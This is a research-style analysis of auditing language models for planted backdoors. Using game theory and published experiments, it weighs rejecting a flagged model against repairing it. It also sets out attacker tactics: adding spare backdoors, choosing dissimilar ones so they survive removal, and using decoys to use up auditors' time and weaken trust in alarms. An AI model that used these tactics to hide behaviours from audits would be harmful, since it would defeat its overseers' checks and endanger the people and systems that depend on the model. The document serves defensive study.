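A planter who expects an audit can plant several harmful behaviours even if one would be enough. Whether the extra behaviours help depends on what the auditor does after finding one. If the auditor's rule is to reject the model, each extra behaviour gives the auditor another chance to catch the planter, but if the rule is to repair the model, the planter succeeds when the audit misses even one behaviour.

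### What a spare is worth

Suppose the auditor examines 20 of 100 places with a hit rate of 1, and the planter puts each behaviour in a different place. By the sampling formula for broken seals, the chance that the audit misses all three of three planted behaviours is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98, or 50.8 per cent, so it finds at least one 49.2 per cent of the time. The same calculation with examined places gives the chance that it finds all three, which is 20/100 × 19/99 × 18/98, or 0.7 per cent. At least one of the three therefore survives a repair 99.3 per cent of the time.

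| Behaviours planted (r) | Audit finds at least one (planter fails under the reject rule) | At least one survives (planter succeeds under the repair rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 68% | 99.98% |

Adding a second, spare behaviour changes the outcome only if the audit finds one of the two and misses the other. There is a 16.2 per cent chance that the audit finds only the original, and the same chance that it finds only the spare. Under the repair rule, the planter now succeeds when the audit finds only the original, because the spare remains in the model, so the planter's chance of success rises from 80 to 96.2 per cent. Under the reject rule, the planter now fails when the audit finds only the spare, so the chance of success falls from 80 to 63.8 per cent.

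Games about smuggled goods usually have neither effect. In McCann and Dahan's port game, the payoff is the total value of the goods the inspector detects. Twenty random checks in 100 places would intercept a fifth of the goods on average, however many items the smuggler sent. Redundant behaviours are different because the planter gets everything they wanted if even one behaviour goes undetected.

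### How large the audit has to be

Suppose the planter would lose only a quarter of the gain if caught, so that the deterrence threshold is 80 per cent. The number of places the auditor needs then depends on both the number of behaviours and the rule:

| Behaviours planted | Places needed for an 80% chance of finding at least one | Places needed for an 80% chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
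| 2 | 55 | 90 |
| 3 | 42 | 93 |
| 5 | 27 | 96 |

An auditor who follows the reject rule has to plan for a single planted behaviour, because a planter who expects rejection will plant only one. An audit of 42 places finds a single behaviour only 42 per cent of the time, though it might be enough if planters planted spares. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.25, planting one behaviour is then worth 0.58 − 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.48. The auditor has to examine 80 places to reduce this value to zero, or 81 to make it negative.

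Avenhaus and Krieger describe a smuggling game, published by Hohzaki in 2011, that has a similar result. The smuggler can divide a cargo into portions and move them on different nights, but capture ends the game. If the chance of capture doesn't depend on the size of the load, the smuggler does best to move the whole cargo in one night, because each extra trip is another chance to be caught.

Several behaviours may also bring separate gains, for example by opening the systems of different companies. The planter may then plant more than one, even if it expects the auditor to reject the model after finding any of them. In an example where each behaviour is worth 1 and the auditor examines 20 places, the planter gets none of the gains and loses 0.25 if the auditor finds anything. Planting one behaviour is then worth 0.75 on average, planting four is worth 1.46, and planting five is worth 1.43.

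Even so, an audit that makes one behaviour unprofitable under the reject rule makes any number unprofitable. Let x be the chance that a single behaviour escapes, and G its value. One behaviour is unprofitable if the loss L is at least Gx/(1 − x). The chance that r behaviours all escape is at most x^r, so the expected gain is at most rGx^r. The expected loss is at least

(1 − x^r)L ≥ Gx(1 + x + … + x^(r − 1)) ≥ rGx^r,

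because each of the r terms in the bracket is at least x^(r − 1). The auditor can therefore plan for one behaviour without knowing how many the planter would like to use.

### Penalties, removal budgets and wider searches

Under the repair rule, spares help the planter most when there is no penalty for being found. Suppose the auditor repairs the model but the planter still loses L if the audit finds any planted behaviour. With one spare, the planter gains an extra G when the audit finds only the original, and loses an extra L when it finds only the spare. These outcomes are equally likely, so adding the spare benefits the planter only if L is less than G. With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and an audit of 20 places, a planter breaks even on average with one behaviour and loses 0.48 on average with two.

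If L is smaller than G, however, repair undermines deterrence. When L is 0.25, an audit of 80 places reduces the value of planting a single behaviour to zero. With five behaviours, the same audit almost always finds at least one, but at least one also survives 68 per cent of the time, so planting is worth 0.43. A planter who adds enough extra behaviours can count on a net gain close to G − L unless the auditor examines nearly every place.

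The auditor can remove at most m behaviours, the removal budget. If the model has three and the budget is two, one survives even a perfect audit of every place. A planter who knows the budget can plant m + 1 behaviours so that at least one survives. The limit matters mainly in large audits. An audit of 20 places finds all three behaviours only 0.7 per cent of the time, so a budget of two is rarely too small. An audit of 80 places finds all three 51 per cent of the time, but with a budget of two the auditor could never remove them all.

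That changes if removing one behaviour also removes others. Suppose removing a behaviour clears a second one with probability s, whether or not the auditor knows about the second. A spare then survives the removal of the original with probability 1 − s, but if the auditor finds and removes the spare, the original is also cleared with probability s. If s is above one half, adding a single spare hurts the planter even under the repair rule. In experiments on a small model, Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors by removing one they knew about, which would put s well above one half.

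An auditor can also repair the model but search more widely after finding a behaviour. If the hit rate is 1 and any find leads the auditor to check all the remaining places, three planted behaviours survive only when the original sample misses them all, which happens 50.8 per cent of the time. The planter does as badly as under rejection, and the auditor keeps the model. With a hit rate of one half, the advantage largely disappears. Even if the auditor checks every place afresh after a find, at least one of three behaviours survives 92 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a behaviour planted alone.

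*Caching and Accumulation Games* (Zólomv, Jánosik and colleagues, 2023) analyses a related problem, the Multiple Caching Game, in which the searcher has to find everything. A hider puts treasures in boxes, and the searcher names a set of boxes each turn. If any of them holds a treasure, the hider hands one over and the searcher gets another turn. Otherwise the searcher loses. With 100 boxes and 20 named each turn, the paper's formula gives the searcher a 20 per cent chance of collecting one treasure, 7.9 per cent for two and 4.7 per cent for three. Choosing again after each find is better than making one draw of 20 places, which finds all three behaviours 0.7 per cent of the time, but the searcher's chance still falls sharply as the number of treasures rises.

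### How many behaviours remain after a find

An auditor who has found one behaviour needs to estimate how many are left, and the estimate depends on how the behaviours were planted. Suppose 90 per cent of models are clean, 5 per cent contain one planted behaviour and 5 per cent contain three, so the average model has 0.2 behaviours. The auditor examines 20 of 100 places with perfect detection and finds exactly one behaviour. This happens in 20 per cent of models with one behaviour and 39 per cent of models with three, so the chance that this model had three is 39/59, or 66 per cent. On average, 1.3 behaviours remain. If the auditor had found nothing, the expected number remaining would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.12.

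Now suppose the behaviours are ordinary faults that arise independently, with a 0.2 per cent chance in each place. The average is again 0.2 per model. But a fault in one place is no evidence about any other, so the auditor should expect 0.16 faults in the 80 unexamined places whatever it finds in the first 20. In the first example, finding a behaviour raises the estimate because it shows that somebody has tampered with the model and may have planted more than one.

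In a third case, the planter expects rejection and has planted only one behaviour, so none remain once the auditor finds it. The same discovery can therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending on which rule the planter expected.

### Whether the auditor would really reject the model

This creates a problem for the reject rule. Let V be what the auditor loses by giving up the model, H the harm from a surviving behaviour, and ρ the chance that one survives after repair. If we ignore the cost of the repair itself, the auditor prefers rejection when ρH is greater than V. With H = 10 and V = 2, rejection is better if ρ is above 20 per cent. But if planters believe the threat of rejection and plant only one behaviour, ρ is zero once the auditor has found it. The auditor would then prefer to repair the model, and planters who foresee this will plant extra behaviours.

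In a simple version of this game, suppose the planter chooses between one behaviour and two and faces no penalty, and the auditor again examines 20 places with perfect detection. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, both randomise. The auditor rejects half of the models in which it finds exactly one behaviour, because at that rate a spare is as likely to hurt the planter as to help. About 13 per cent of planters use a spare, which makes ρ exactly 20 per cent and leaves the auditor indifferent between the two rules. An auditor who could commit to rejecting slightly more than half of these models would remove the incentive to plant a spare.

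The threat is weakest when a model is already in use, because V then includes the cost of replacing it. The US Department of Defense recently had to replace Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because of a dispute over restrictions on military use. According to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the military had six months to phase out a model already widely embedded in its systems. Replacing a model because of a hidden behaviour would involve similar practical difficulties.

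Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some users resisted the change by delaying it or preparing to go back to Claude, expecting the dispute to end. One contractor considered Claude the best model available and said that a replacement often answered the same question inconsistently. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer.

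The department eventually stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report citing the BBC, says that the department missed its August target by about two months because several systems contained the model. This suggests that a determined customer can reject even a valuable model, at least when other companies offer alternatives. But a rejected model may stay in use for months. If the department had rejected Claude because of a backdoor, the planter could have kept using the backdoor during that time unless the department had blocked the trigger.

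Delay can make rejecting a model more expensive. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) recalls that another congressional committee warned about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Mostly small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security committee, which argues for limits on Chinese AI models, expects these models to be harder to trace than network equipment because developers can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products.

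An auditor can make the threat of rejection more believable by lowering V or by giving up the power to decide. A customer who keeps a second model tested and ready loses less by rejecting the first. A contract can also end automatically once a planted behaviour is confirmed, or leave the decision to an outside auditor who doesn't bear the cost of replacement. The threat is most believable before anyone has adopted the model, when V is only the difference in value between it and the next best one.

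The replacement may have a backdoor too. If the chance of this is π, rejecting the model reduces the expected harm by only (ρ − π)H. With ρ = 66 per cent, π = 10 per cent and H = 10, rejection is worthwhile if V is below 5.6, compared with 6.6 if the replacement were certain to have no backdoor.

### Behaviours that auditors find or miss together

The calculations above assume, as McCann and Dahan do for smuggled items, that finding one behaviour doesn't change the chance of recognising another in a place the auditor examines. This assumption is doubtful for behaviours that the planter trained in by the same method. Success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on the training method, so behaviours that share a method may be similarly easy or hard to find. However, each *AuditBench* model had only one planted behaviour, so we can't tell from the results how often an auditor would find two together.

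Suppose a planter plants three behaviours, and an auditor examines every place and has a 50 per cent chance of detecting each behaviour. If the misses are independent, the audit finds at least one behaviour 87.5 per cent of the time and all three 12.5 per cent of the time. If the auditor finds all three when they recognise the planter's method and none when they don't, both figures are 50 per cent. In that case, planting extra behaviours doesn't increase the planter's risk under the reject rule or improve their chances under the repair rule.

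Whether the misses are independent matters less when the auditor examines few places, because the main risk is then looking in the wrong ones. With 20 places examined and a hit rate of one half, the audit finds at least one of three behaviours 27 per cent of the time if the misses are independent, and 25 per cent if examining the right places would reveal either all three behaviours or none.

The planter can choose how similar the behaviours are. If a full audit detects behaviours at the success rates for *AuditBench*'s hardest and easiest groups, 22 and 51 per cent, a single behaviour of the harder-to-detect kind survives 78 per cent of the time. Adding one of the easier kind raises the chance that something survives a repair to 89 per cent, if the misses are independent. Under the reject rule, the same addition would raise the chance of detection from 22 to 62 per cent. A planter who expects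 repair therefore has a reason to vary the methods, while one who expects rejection should use only the method hardest to detect.

Some audits don't sample places. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that retrains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples, which can reveal hidden behaviours without a search for the context that triggers them. It worked in controlled settings, but its developers say it still needs to be compared with other methods. Because such a test doesn't depend on the number of places examined, the sampling formula does not show how spares would affect the result. An auditor would have to measure that on models with several planted behaviours.

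### Contests that continue after detection

So far, the planter has released only one model. When a supplier releases a series of versions, the auditor also has to decide whether to keep dealing with the supplier after finding a planted behaviour. Avenhaus and Krieger compare games that end at the first detection with games that continue. Von Stengel ends his game, in which the inspector's odds don't depend on how many violations the inspectee plans, at detection, on the grounds that an identified violator comes under much tighter surveillance. The violator keeps the gains from earlier undetected violations.

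In Sakaguchi's 1977 game, play continues after a detection, and the inspectee must commit a fixed number of violations. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect every round with equal probability. With ten versions of a model and two audits, each violation then has an 80% chance of success. If the inspectee gains 1 for each success and loses 1 for each detected violation, each violation is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, however many others there are.

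| Planned violations | Supplier's average gain if detection ends the game (von Stengel) | Supplier's average gain if the game continues (Sakaguchi) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 4.8 |

When detection ends the game, each additional violation is worth less than the one before because it puts all later gains at risk, but when the game continues after a detection, the supplier's gain grows in proportion to the number of violations. A buyer who repairs each version and keeps buying from the same supplier therefore encourages repeated planting, unless the penalty for each detection makes every attempt unprofitable. In Sakaguchi's game with two audits in ten rounds, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain.

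The exact figures depend on the details of the games. With one planned violation, the supplier does slightly better in von Stengel's game because it can wait to see when the inspections take place, and stay honest if there are none. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that small changes of this kind can produce completely different strategies. To their knowledge, none of the games with several violations came from the study of a real inspection problem.

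### The strongest case for each rule

The best argument for rejecting the model is that it requires little knowledge. The auditor doesn't need to know how many behaviours the planter used, where the others are or whether the auditor's removal methods work. Any spare behaviours the planter adds increase the chance that the auditor finds at least one, so an audit large enough to detect a single behaviour is also large enough when there are several. Rejection also removes the danger from behaviours the auditor missed, at least for a customer who has not yet adopted the model.

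A stronger argument for repair than the cost of replacing a good model is that rejection can reward sabotage. The reject rule assumes that the planter wants customers to use the model, but a rival of the developer may want the opposite. If one confirmed planted behaviour is enough for rejection, the rival can tamper with some of the developer's training data and hope that an auditor discovers the result. A more thorough audit then makes the sabotage more likely to succeed. Repair removes the rival's gain and spares a developer who was the victim of the tampering.

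The choice between rejecting and repairing the model can also be separate from the penalty for the planter. In the 20-place example, a supplier who stands to lose more than the backdoor is worth has no reason to add a spare, even if the auditor repairs the model. Rejection matters more against anonymous uploaders, whom nobody can punish and who therefore benefit from every spare that survives. Customers often lose little by rejecting an anonymous upload, because if it is an altered copy of an open-weight model, they can usually download the original.

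## What removing one behaviour does to the others

Under the repair rule, a spare helps the planter only if it survives the removal of the behaviours the auditor finds. It may not, because all the behaviours depend on the same weights, so training that removes one can disable others.

### Targeted and blanket removal

Targeted removal gets rid of a behaviour the auditor has already found. If the auditor knows the trigger, it can put the trigger into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally, a method that *Simulate and Eliminate* calls overwrite supervised fine-tuning. Blanket removal changes the model in a way that should suppress any hidden behaviours it contains, including ones nobody has found.

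Most of the effort in targeted removal goes into finding the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, a method that needs no training once the trigger is found. It compares the model's internal activity with and without the trigger, and treats the average difference as the direction in which the backdoor pushes the model. It then edits the weights so that the layers no longer write anything in that direction. NEEDLE left backdoors with the lowest average success rate of the defences compared, and it reduced the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to zero.

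In these experiments, the backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so simply deleting it made the model more willing to give harmful answers. An auditor who tests a repaired model only on general knowledge could miss this damage. NEEDLE avoids it by holding four refusal directions fixed during the edit.

Blanket removal doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it usually has other requirements. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* says that most removal methods rely on a known trigger, a clean reference model or aggressive retraining. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a customer has hired an outside firm to train a model, and still has the original model and some clean training data. The customer trains the original on about a tenth of the data and merges the resulting weights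 with those of the suspect model. The customer also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models against eight attacks. These are the results for Llama-2, a model with seven billion parameters:

| Attack and task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary accuracy before | Ordinary accuracy after |
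|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA, a trigger in several parts (labelling emotions) | 100% | 3.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| BadEdit, direct editing of weights (labelling emotions) | 100% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 84.3% |
| ROME, direct editing of weights (labelling emotions) | 99.0% | 3.6% | 70.9% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, direct editing of weights (labelling emotions) | 100% | 4.2% | 76.0% | 82.4% |
| LWP, tampering with early layers (labelling emotions) | 76.1% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 92.7% |
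| DTBA, a trigger spread over a conversation (chat) | 38.0% | 8.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| AutoPoison, tampered training data (chat) | 31.5% | 0% | 88.5% | 91.0% |
| VPI, a topic as the trigger (chat) | 43.0% | 3.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| VPI (writing code) | 29.0% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 11.6% |

Against CBA, merging alone reduced the success rate from 100 to 12.9 per cent, while the definitions alone reduced it only to 98.2 per cent. Training took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for ordinary retraining.

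Lethe did less well on DeepSeek-R1, where DTBA still worked 16 per cent of the time. In the AutoPoison test on that model, ordinary accuracy fell from 93 to 79 per cent, although the attack had worked only 5 per cent of the time to begin with. When the attacker prepared for the defence, CBA still worked 8.6 to 15.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

A backdoor can also remain usable when its success rate is low. If a planter can try it 20 times and each attempt has an independent 8 per cent chance of working, at least one attempt succeeds 81 per cent of the time. Lethe also needs an original model that the customer trusts. That suits someone checking an altered copy of a well-known open-weight model, but it doesn't help if the original developer planted the backdoor.

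### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Targeted removal can have some of the effect of blanket removal if it spreads to behaviours the auditor hasn't found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on six models from three families, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon, with between one and eight billion parameters. Each model was meant to have eight backdoors, although some of the models learned a few of them only weakly. The backdoors fell into four classes:

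- continuing a text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

The researchers removed one backdoor at a time, each time starting from the model with all eight. They trained the model for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, on ordinary web text. In 1 per cent of the examples they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. They then tried every trigger on 1,000 new texts. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left the backdoors' success rates unchanged, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

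In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the French backdoor worked nearly every time before any backdoors were removed. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors suppressed the French backdoor, but removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged. Most of these effects ran in both directions. For example, removing the French backdoor also suppressed the letter-case ones.

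The fixed sentences were the exception in every model. In the larger Llama model, they still appeared almost 100 per cent of the time, on average, after the researchers had removed a backdoor from another class. But removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of language or tone. Removing it would then alter parts of the model that other backdoors use, while removing the others would leave enough of its mechanism intact for it to keep working. They did not test this explanation directly. Microsoft's scanner also finds fixed outputs most reliably, so the class that best survives the removal of other backdoors may be among the easiest to find.

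The French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models came from the models' original training, and the researchers added the other six later. Removing either language backdoor also removed the other. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors, so removing a backdoor added later can weaken ones from an earlier stage of training.

The removals reduced general ability only slightly. In five of the six models, no removal lowered the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, by more than half a point. In the smallest Llama model, removing the Alice backdoor lowered the score from 36.4 to 34.3 per cent, but the control run lowered it to 33.9, so the extra training on web text was probably responsible. The researchers did not test refusal of harmful requests, where Kim, Lampos and Drayson found damage.

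To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activity of every part of the model when a given trigger was present. This gives each removal a profile, with one number per part. They call the sum of the differences between two profiles the Cross Activation Shift Distance. A small distance means that removing another backdoor changed much the same parts of the model, by similar amounts, as removing the target itself.

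The smaller the distance, the less often the target backdoor still worked. The rank correlation between distance and success rate, which would be 1 if they always rose and fell together, was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

These correlations probably overstate how well the measure explains the differences between backdoors, because they include every step of each training run, and at the start of a run the distance is always large and the backdoor always works. Computing the measure also requires knowing the target backdoor's trigger and having a model from which the target has already been removed, so an auditor can't use it to check whether a removal has affected an unknown backdoor.

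The triggers were also all sequences of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore sequences of that kind. In a small test, the researchers instead used a row of emoji as the trigger for the positive backdoor. Removing the positive backdoor still noticeably affected the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the positive one. The researchers concede that this pair was a poor choice, because other pairs had shown stronger effects.

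### Training a second backdoor on top of the first

An auditor who has found no backdoor can still plant one and then remove it. Huang and colleagues studied this in AI agents, which use tools to send emails, manage files or transfer money. All their experiments used Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The original backdoor made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting files, when it encountered a particular location, network address, language or writing style. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the action, and planted a second backdoor that differed in both.

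The defender's backdoor installed successfully in 100 of 115 valid pairs. Before the defender removed it again, the original backdoors had met these fates:

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognises the trigger but no longer takes the original action | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Fully persistent | 15 |

The original was therefore still detectable in 44 per cent of these pairs. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. The defender's actions in these experiments came from the same list of harmful actions, so a real defender should choose a harmless action. *Don't Shift the Trigger* reports a related problem with a common unlearning method, which moved a trigger's effect to a different class instead of removing it.

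Removing the defender's backdoor also removed most of what remained of the original one. When the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task despite the defender's trigger, the original backdoor then worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 21 of 22 runs. Training the agent instead to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action had the same result in 14 of 18 runs. Few of the original backdoors in these runs had fully persisted beforehand, so the figures may overstate the effect. Training the agent to carry on with the task lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points. Without any of this training, the model completed only 50 to 69 per cent of them, depending on the type of task.

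Other teams report similar success with this strategy. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reduced the average success rate of unknown backdoors to 4.41 per cent. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) substantially weakened backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Its method assumes that the defender knows the backdoor's purpose but not its trigger.

Backdoors were harder to overwrite when a model contained several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four in the same model, adding the defender's own backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36 per cent. Removing the defender's backdoor afterwards still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. Removing an original backdoor whose trigger the defender knew cleared 52 of 60 others: 4 of 6 in models with two backdoors, all 18 in models with three, and 30 of 36 in models with four. Removing a backdoor triggered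 by a network address was much less effective against the others than removing one triggered by a location, a language or a style.

An agent can also stop taking the harmful action while keeping traces of the trigger. Huang and colleagues found signs in the middle layers of one repaired model that it still detected the original trigger, although it behaved normally. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that, in image classifiers, other inputs can still produce the behaviour after a known trigger has been neutralised.

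### Why the two studies differ

The agent study's closest match to Bouger and colleagues' results is the test in which the defender knew one of the original triggers. Removal spread to 87 per cent of the other backdoors in that test, whereas in Bouger and colleagues' models removal often failed to reach another class. The agent study's 56 per cent is not comparable because it measures the effect of the defender adding a backdoor, before any removal.

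The agents' backdoors had more in common with one another than Bouger and colleagues' did. In each case, the agent said it had recognised a trigger, interrupted the user's task and used a tool to do something harmful. Learning to carry on with the task is a good response to all of these. Bouger and colleagues' backdoors changed the text in four different ways, and learning not to switch to French would not obviously stop a model from writing a fixed sentence.

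The agents were also trained more intensively. Huang and colleagues mixed triggered and ordinary examples in equal numbers, while Bouger and colleagues put the trigger in only 1 per cent of examples. The removal spread further when Bouger and colleagues raised this share or made each training step larger. Some of the difference between the studies may therefore come from the training rather than the backdoors.

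The agent study also lacks a control run in which an already backdoored model receives the same amount of training on ordinary examples alone, so ordinary forgetting may have caused some of the erasures. Bouger and colleagues ruled this out for their models, but their training was much lighter and used web text instead of records of agents at work.

### What spread does to the value of a spare

Let g be the probability (written s in the previous section) that removing one behaviour also removes another. If removals act independently, a behaviour the auditor has not found remains after m removals with probability (1 − g)^m. With g = 0.5, a third, unfound behaviour remains after two removals 25 per cent of the time.

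Suppose again that the auditor examines 20 of 100 places with a hit rate of 1 and removes whatever it finds. If the planter has planted three behaviours, the audit finds none of them 50.8 per cent of the time, one 39.1 per cent, two 9.4 per cent and all three 0.7 per cent. After one find, at least one of the other two survives with probability 1 − g². After two finds, the remaining one survives with probability (1 − g)². The chance that the planter still has a working behaviour is therefore

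0.508 + 0.391(1 − g²) + 0.094(1 − g)².

The table compares this with planting one or two behaviours:

| Spread probability g | One planted | Two planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 0.87 | 80% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| 1 | 80% | 63.8% | 50.8% |

At g = 0.87, the rate in the agent study, spares hurt the planter almost as much under the repair rule as under the reject rule. A single spare stops helping the planter once g passes 0.5, and a pair stops helping once g passes about 0.55. But spread has no effect when the audit finds no behaviour, so a planter of three behaviours still succeeds about half of the time even when g = 1.

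Spread also makes a small removal budget less of a problem for the auditor. With a budget of two and g = 0.5, planting three behaviours no longer guarantees that one survives. The planter needs eight for a better than 80 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining six still works.

These figures assume that surviving one removal doesn't make a behaviour more likely to survive the next, but the experiments suggest that it does. Suppose that half of all behaviours disappear whenever the auditor removes another one, and the other half never do. The average g is still 0.5, but a behaviour survives the removal of two others 50 per cent of the time, rather than 25 per cent. The fixed sentences were close to the half that never disappear, since removing backdoors from other classes hardly affected them.

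### A planter who chooses dissimilar behaviours

The planter can influence g by choosing which behaviours to combine. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help an attacker design backdoors that survive when others are removed. In the 20-place example, a spare behaviour with g = 0.87 lowers the planter's chance of success from 80 to 68 per cent, while one with g = 0.1 raises it to 93 per cent. A planter who expects repair should therefore make the behaviours as different as possible.

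That may be difficult if the spares have to serve the same purpose. Iwahana and colleagues compared how a model's internal activity changed under different triggers that all made it answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, where 1 means they point in the same direction. So changing only the trigger may not lower g much. A planter could choose behaviours with different effects, but some of those may be less useful. For example, a backdoor that makes the model produce a fixed sentence resists the removal of other backdoors, but it wouldn't give anyone access to a payments company's systems.

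In the agent study, the planter had more ways to keep a backdoor from being removed. All the backdoors led to harmful actions, yet 15 of the 100 originals persisted fully after the defender added another. None of the 15 had the same type of trigger as the defender's. A defender could respond by planting and removing backdoors with several types of trigger, but each round takes more training and may further reduce the model's abilities. Persistence also depended on the planter's training examples. When Huang and colleagues retrained five persistent backdoors on examples from a different source, the new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's backdoor then erased four of them.

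An auditor can estimate g by planting several test behaviours in a copy of the model, removing one and checking the rest. The estimate applies only to behaviours like the test behaviours, and the planter may have chosen something else. The auditor should therefore assume that g is close to zero when deciding how many places to examine, unless it has good reason to think the planter's behaviours are alike.

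## Decoys and false alarms

A planter can also protect a harmful behaviour by adding decoys, such as a harmless habit of switching languages mid-answer. Decoys take up time the auditor needs to investigate real alarms. They also make real alarms less believable, because an auditor who keeps finding innocent explanations will come to expect another one.

### Using up the auditor's time

Suppose an audit raises ten equally suspicious alarms, nine from decoys and one from a harmful behaviour, and the auditor has time to investigate three of them. The chance that these three include the one from the harmful behaviour is 30 per cent. If a quick first check can rule out six of the decoys, the auditor can investigate three of the remaining four alarms, and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

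This greatly affects deterrence. Even if the audit covers every place and never misses a behaviour, a 30 per cent chance of investigating the right alarm deters only planters who would lose more than 2.3 times their gain if caught. A 75 per cent chance deters those who would lose more than a third of their gain.

The first look doesn't have to be very reliable to help. If it wrongly clears the real alarm one time in five, the auditor still investigates that alarm 60 per cent of the time (0.8 × 75 per cent). The first look stops helping only if it wrongly clears the real alarm at least 60 per cent of the time.

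Random sampling also weakens decoys. Suppose the planter scatters nine decoys over 100 places, and the auditor examines 20 places that happen to include the one with the harmful behaviour. On average, the other 19 contain only 1.7 decoys, so three investigations are usually enough. The planter would need about 47 decoys for those 19 places to contain nine on average. But an oddity that appears in every conversation, such as a strange turn of phrase, can raise an alarm in every place the auditor examines.

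Whether a planter should combine decoys with spares depends on the auditor's rule. If the planter adds two spares to the nine decoys, the audit raises 12 alarms, three of them real. An auditor who investigates three alarms has a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one real one, so the spares about double the risk of rejection. Under the repair rule, the auditor has to pick out all three real alarms, which has a one in 220 chance of happening.

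### Making alarms less believable

The more often an audit raises alarms for clean models, the less likely any given alarm is to be correct. Suppose 1 per cent of models contain a planted behaviour, and an audit raises an alarm for 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would raise alarms for 80 of the 100 with a planted behaviour and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14 per cent, would be correct. If harmless oddities pushed the false-alarm rate up to 30 per cent, there would be 2,970 false alarms, and fewer than 3 per cent of all alarms would be correct.

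This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If t is the share of models with a planted behaviour, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

th / (th + (1 − t)a).

If 14 per cent of alarms are correct, rejecting a model because of an alarm alone makes sense only if the harm from a planted behaviour is more than seven times the value of the model. If 2.6 per cent are correct, the harm must be more than 38 times the value.

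Decoys have this effect only if clean models show similar oddities. Suppose every planter uses decoys, but only 2 per cent of clean models have similar oddities. Finding one then raises the chance that the model has been tampered with from 1 per cent to 34 per cent, so the decoys help reveal the tampering.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how detection rates varied with the rate of false alarms. The auditor was an AI agent that checked models customers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It could see the training data and query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and it gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful models and five harmless ones. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1 per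 cent, and 60.1 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

If 1 per cent of models were harmful, 36 per cent of alarms would be correct at the lower false-alarm rate and 11 per cent at the higher one. Accepting the higher rate would catch about four more harmful models in every 10,000 models tested and produce about 400 more false alarms. The best set of tools also depended on the false-alarm rate allowed. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool detected 6.2 per cent of harmful models, while an agent with fewer tools detected 45.3 per cent.

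These false-alarm rates come from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1 per cent is a single audit. Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because ordinary training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

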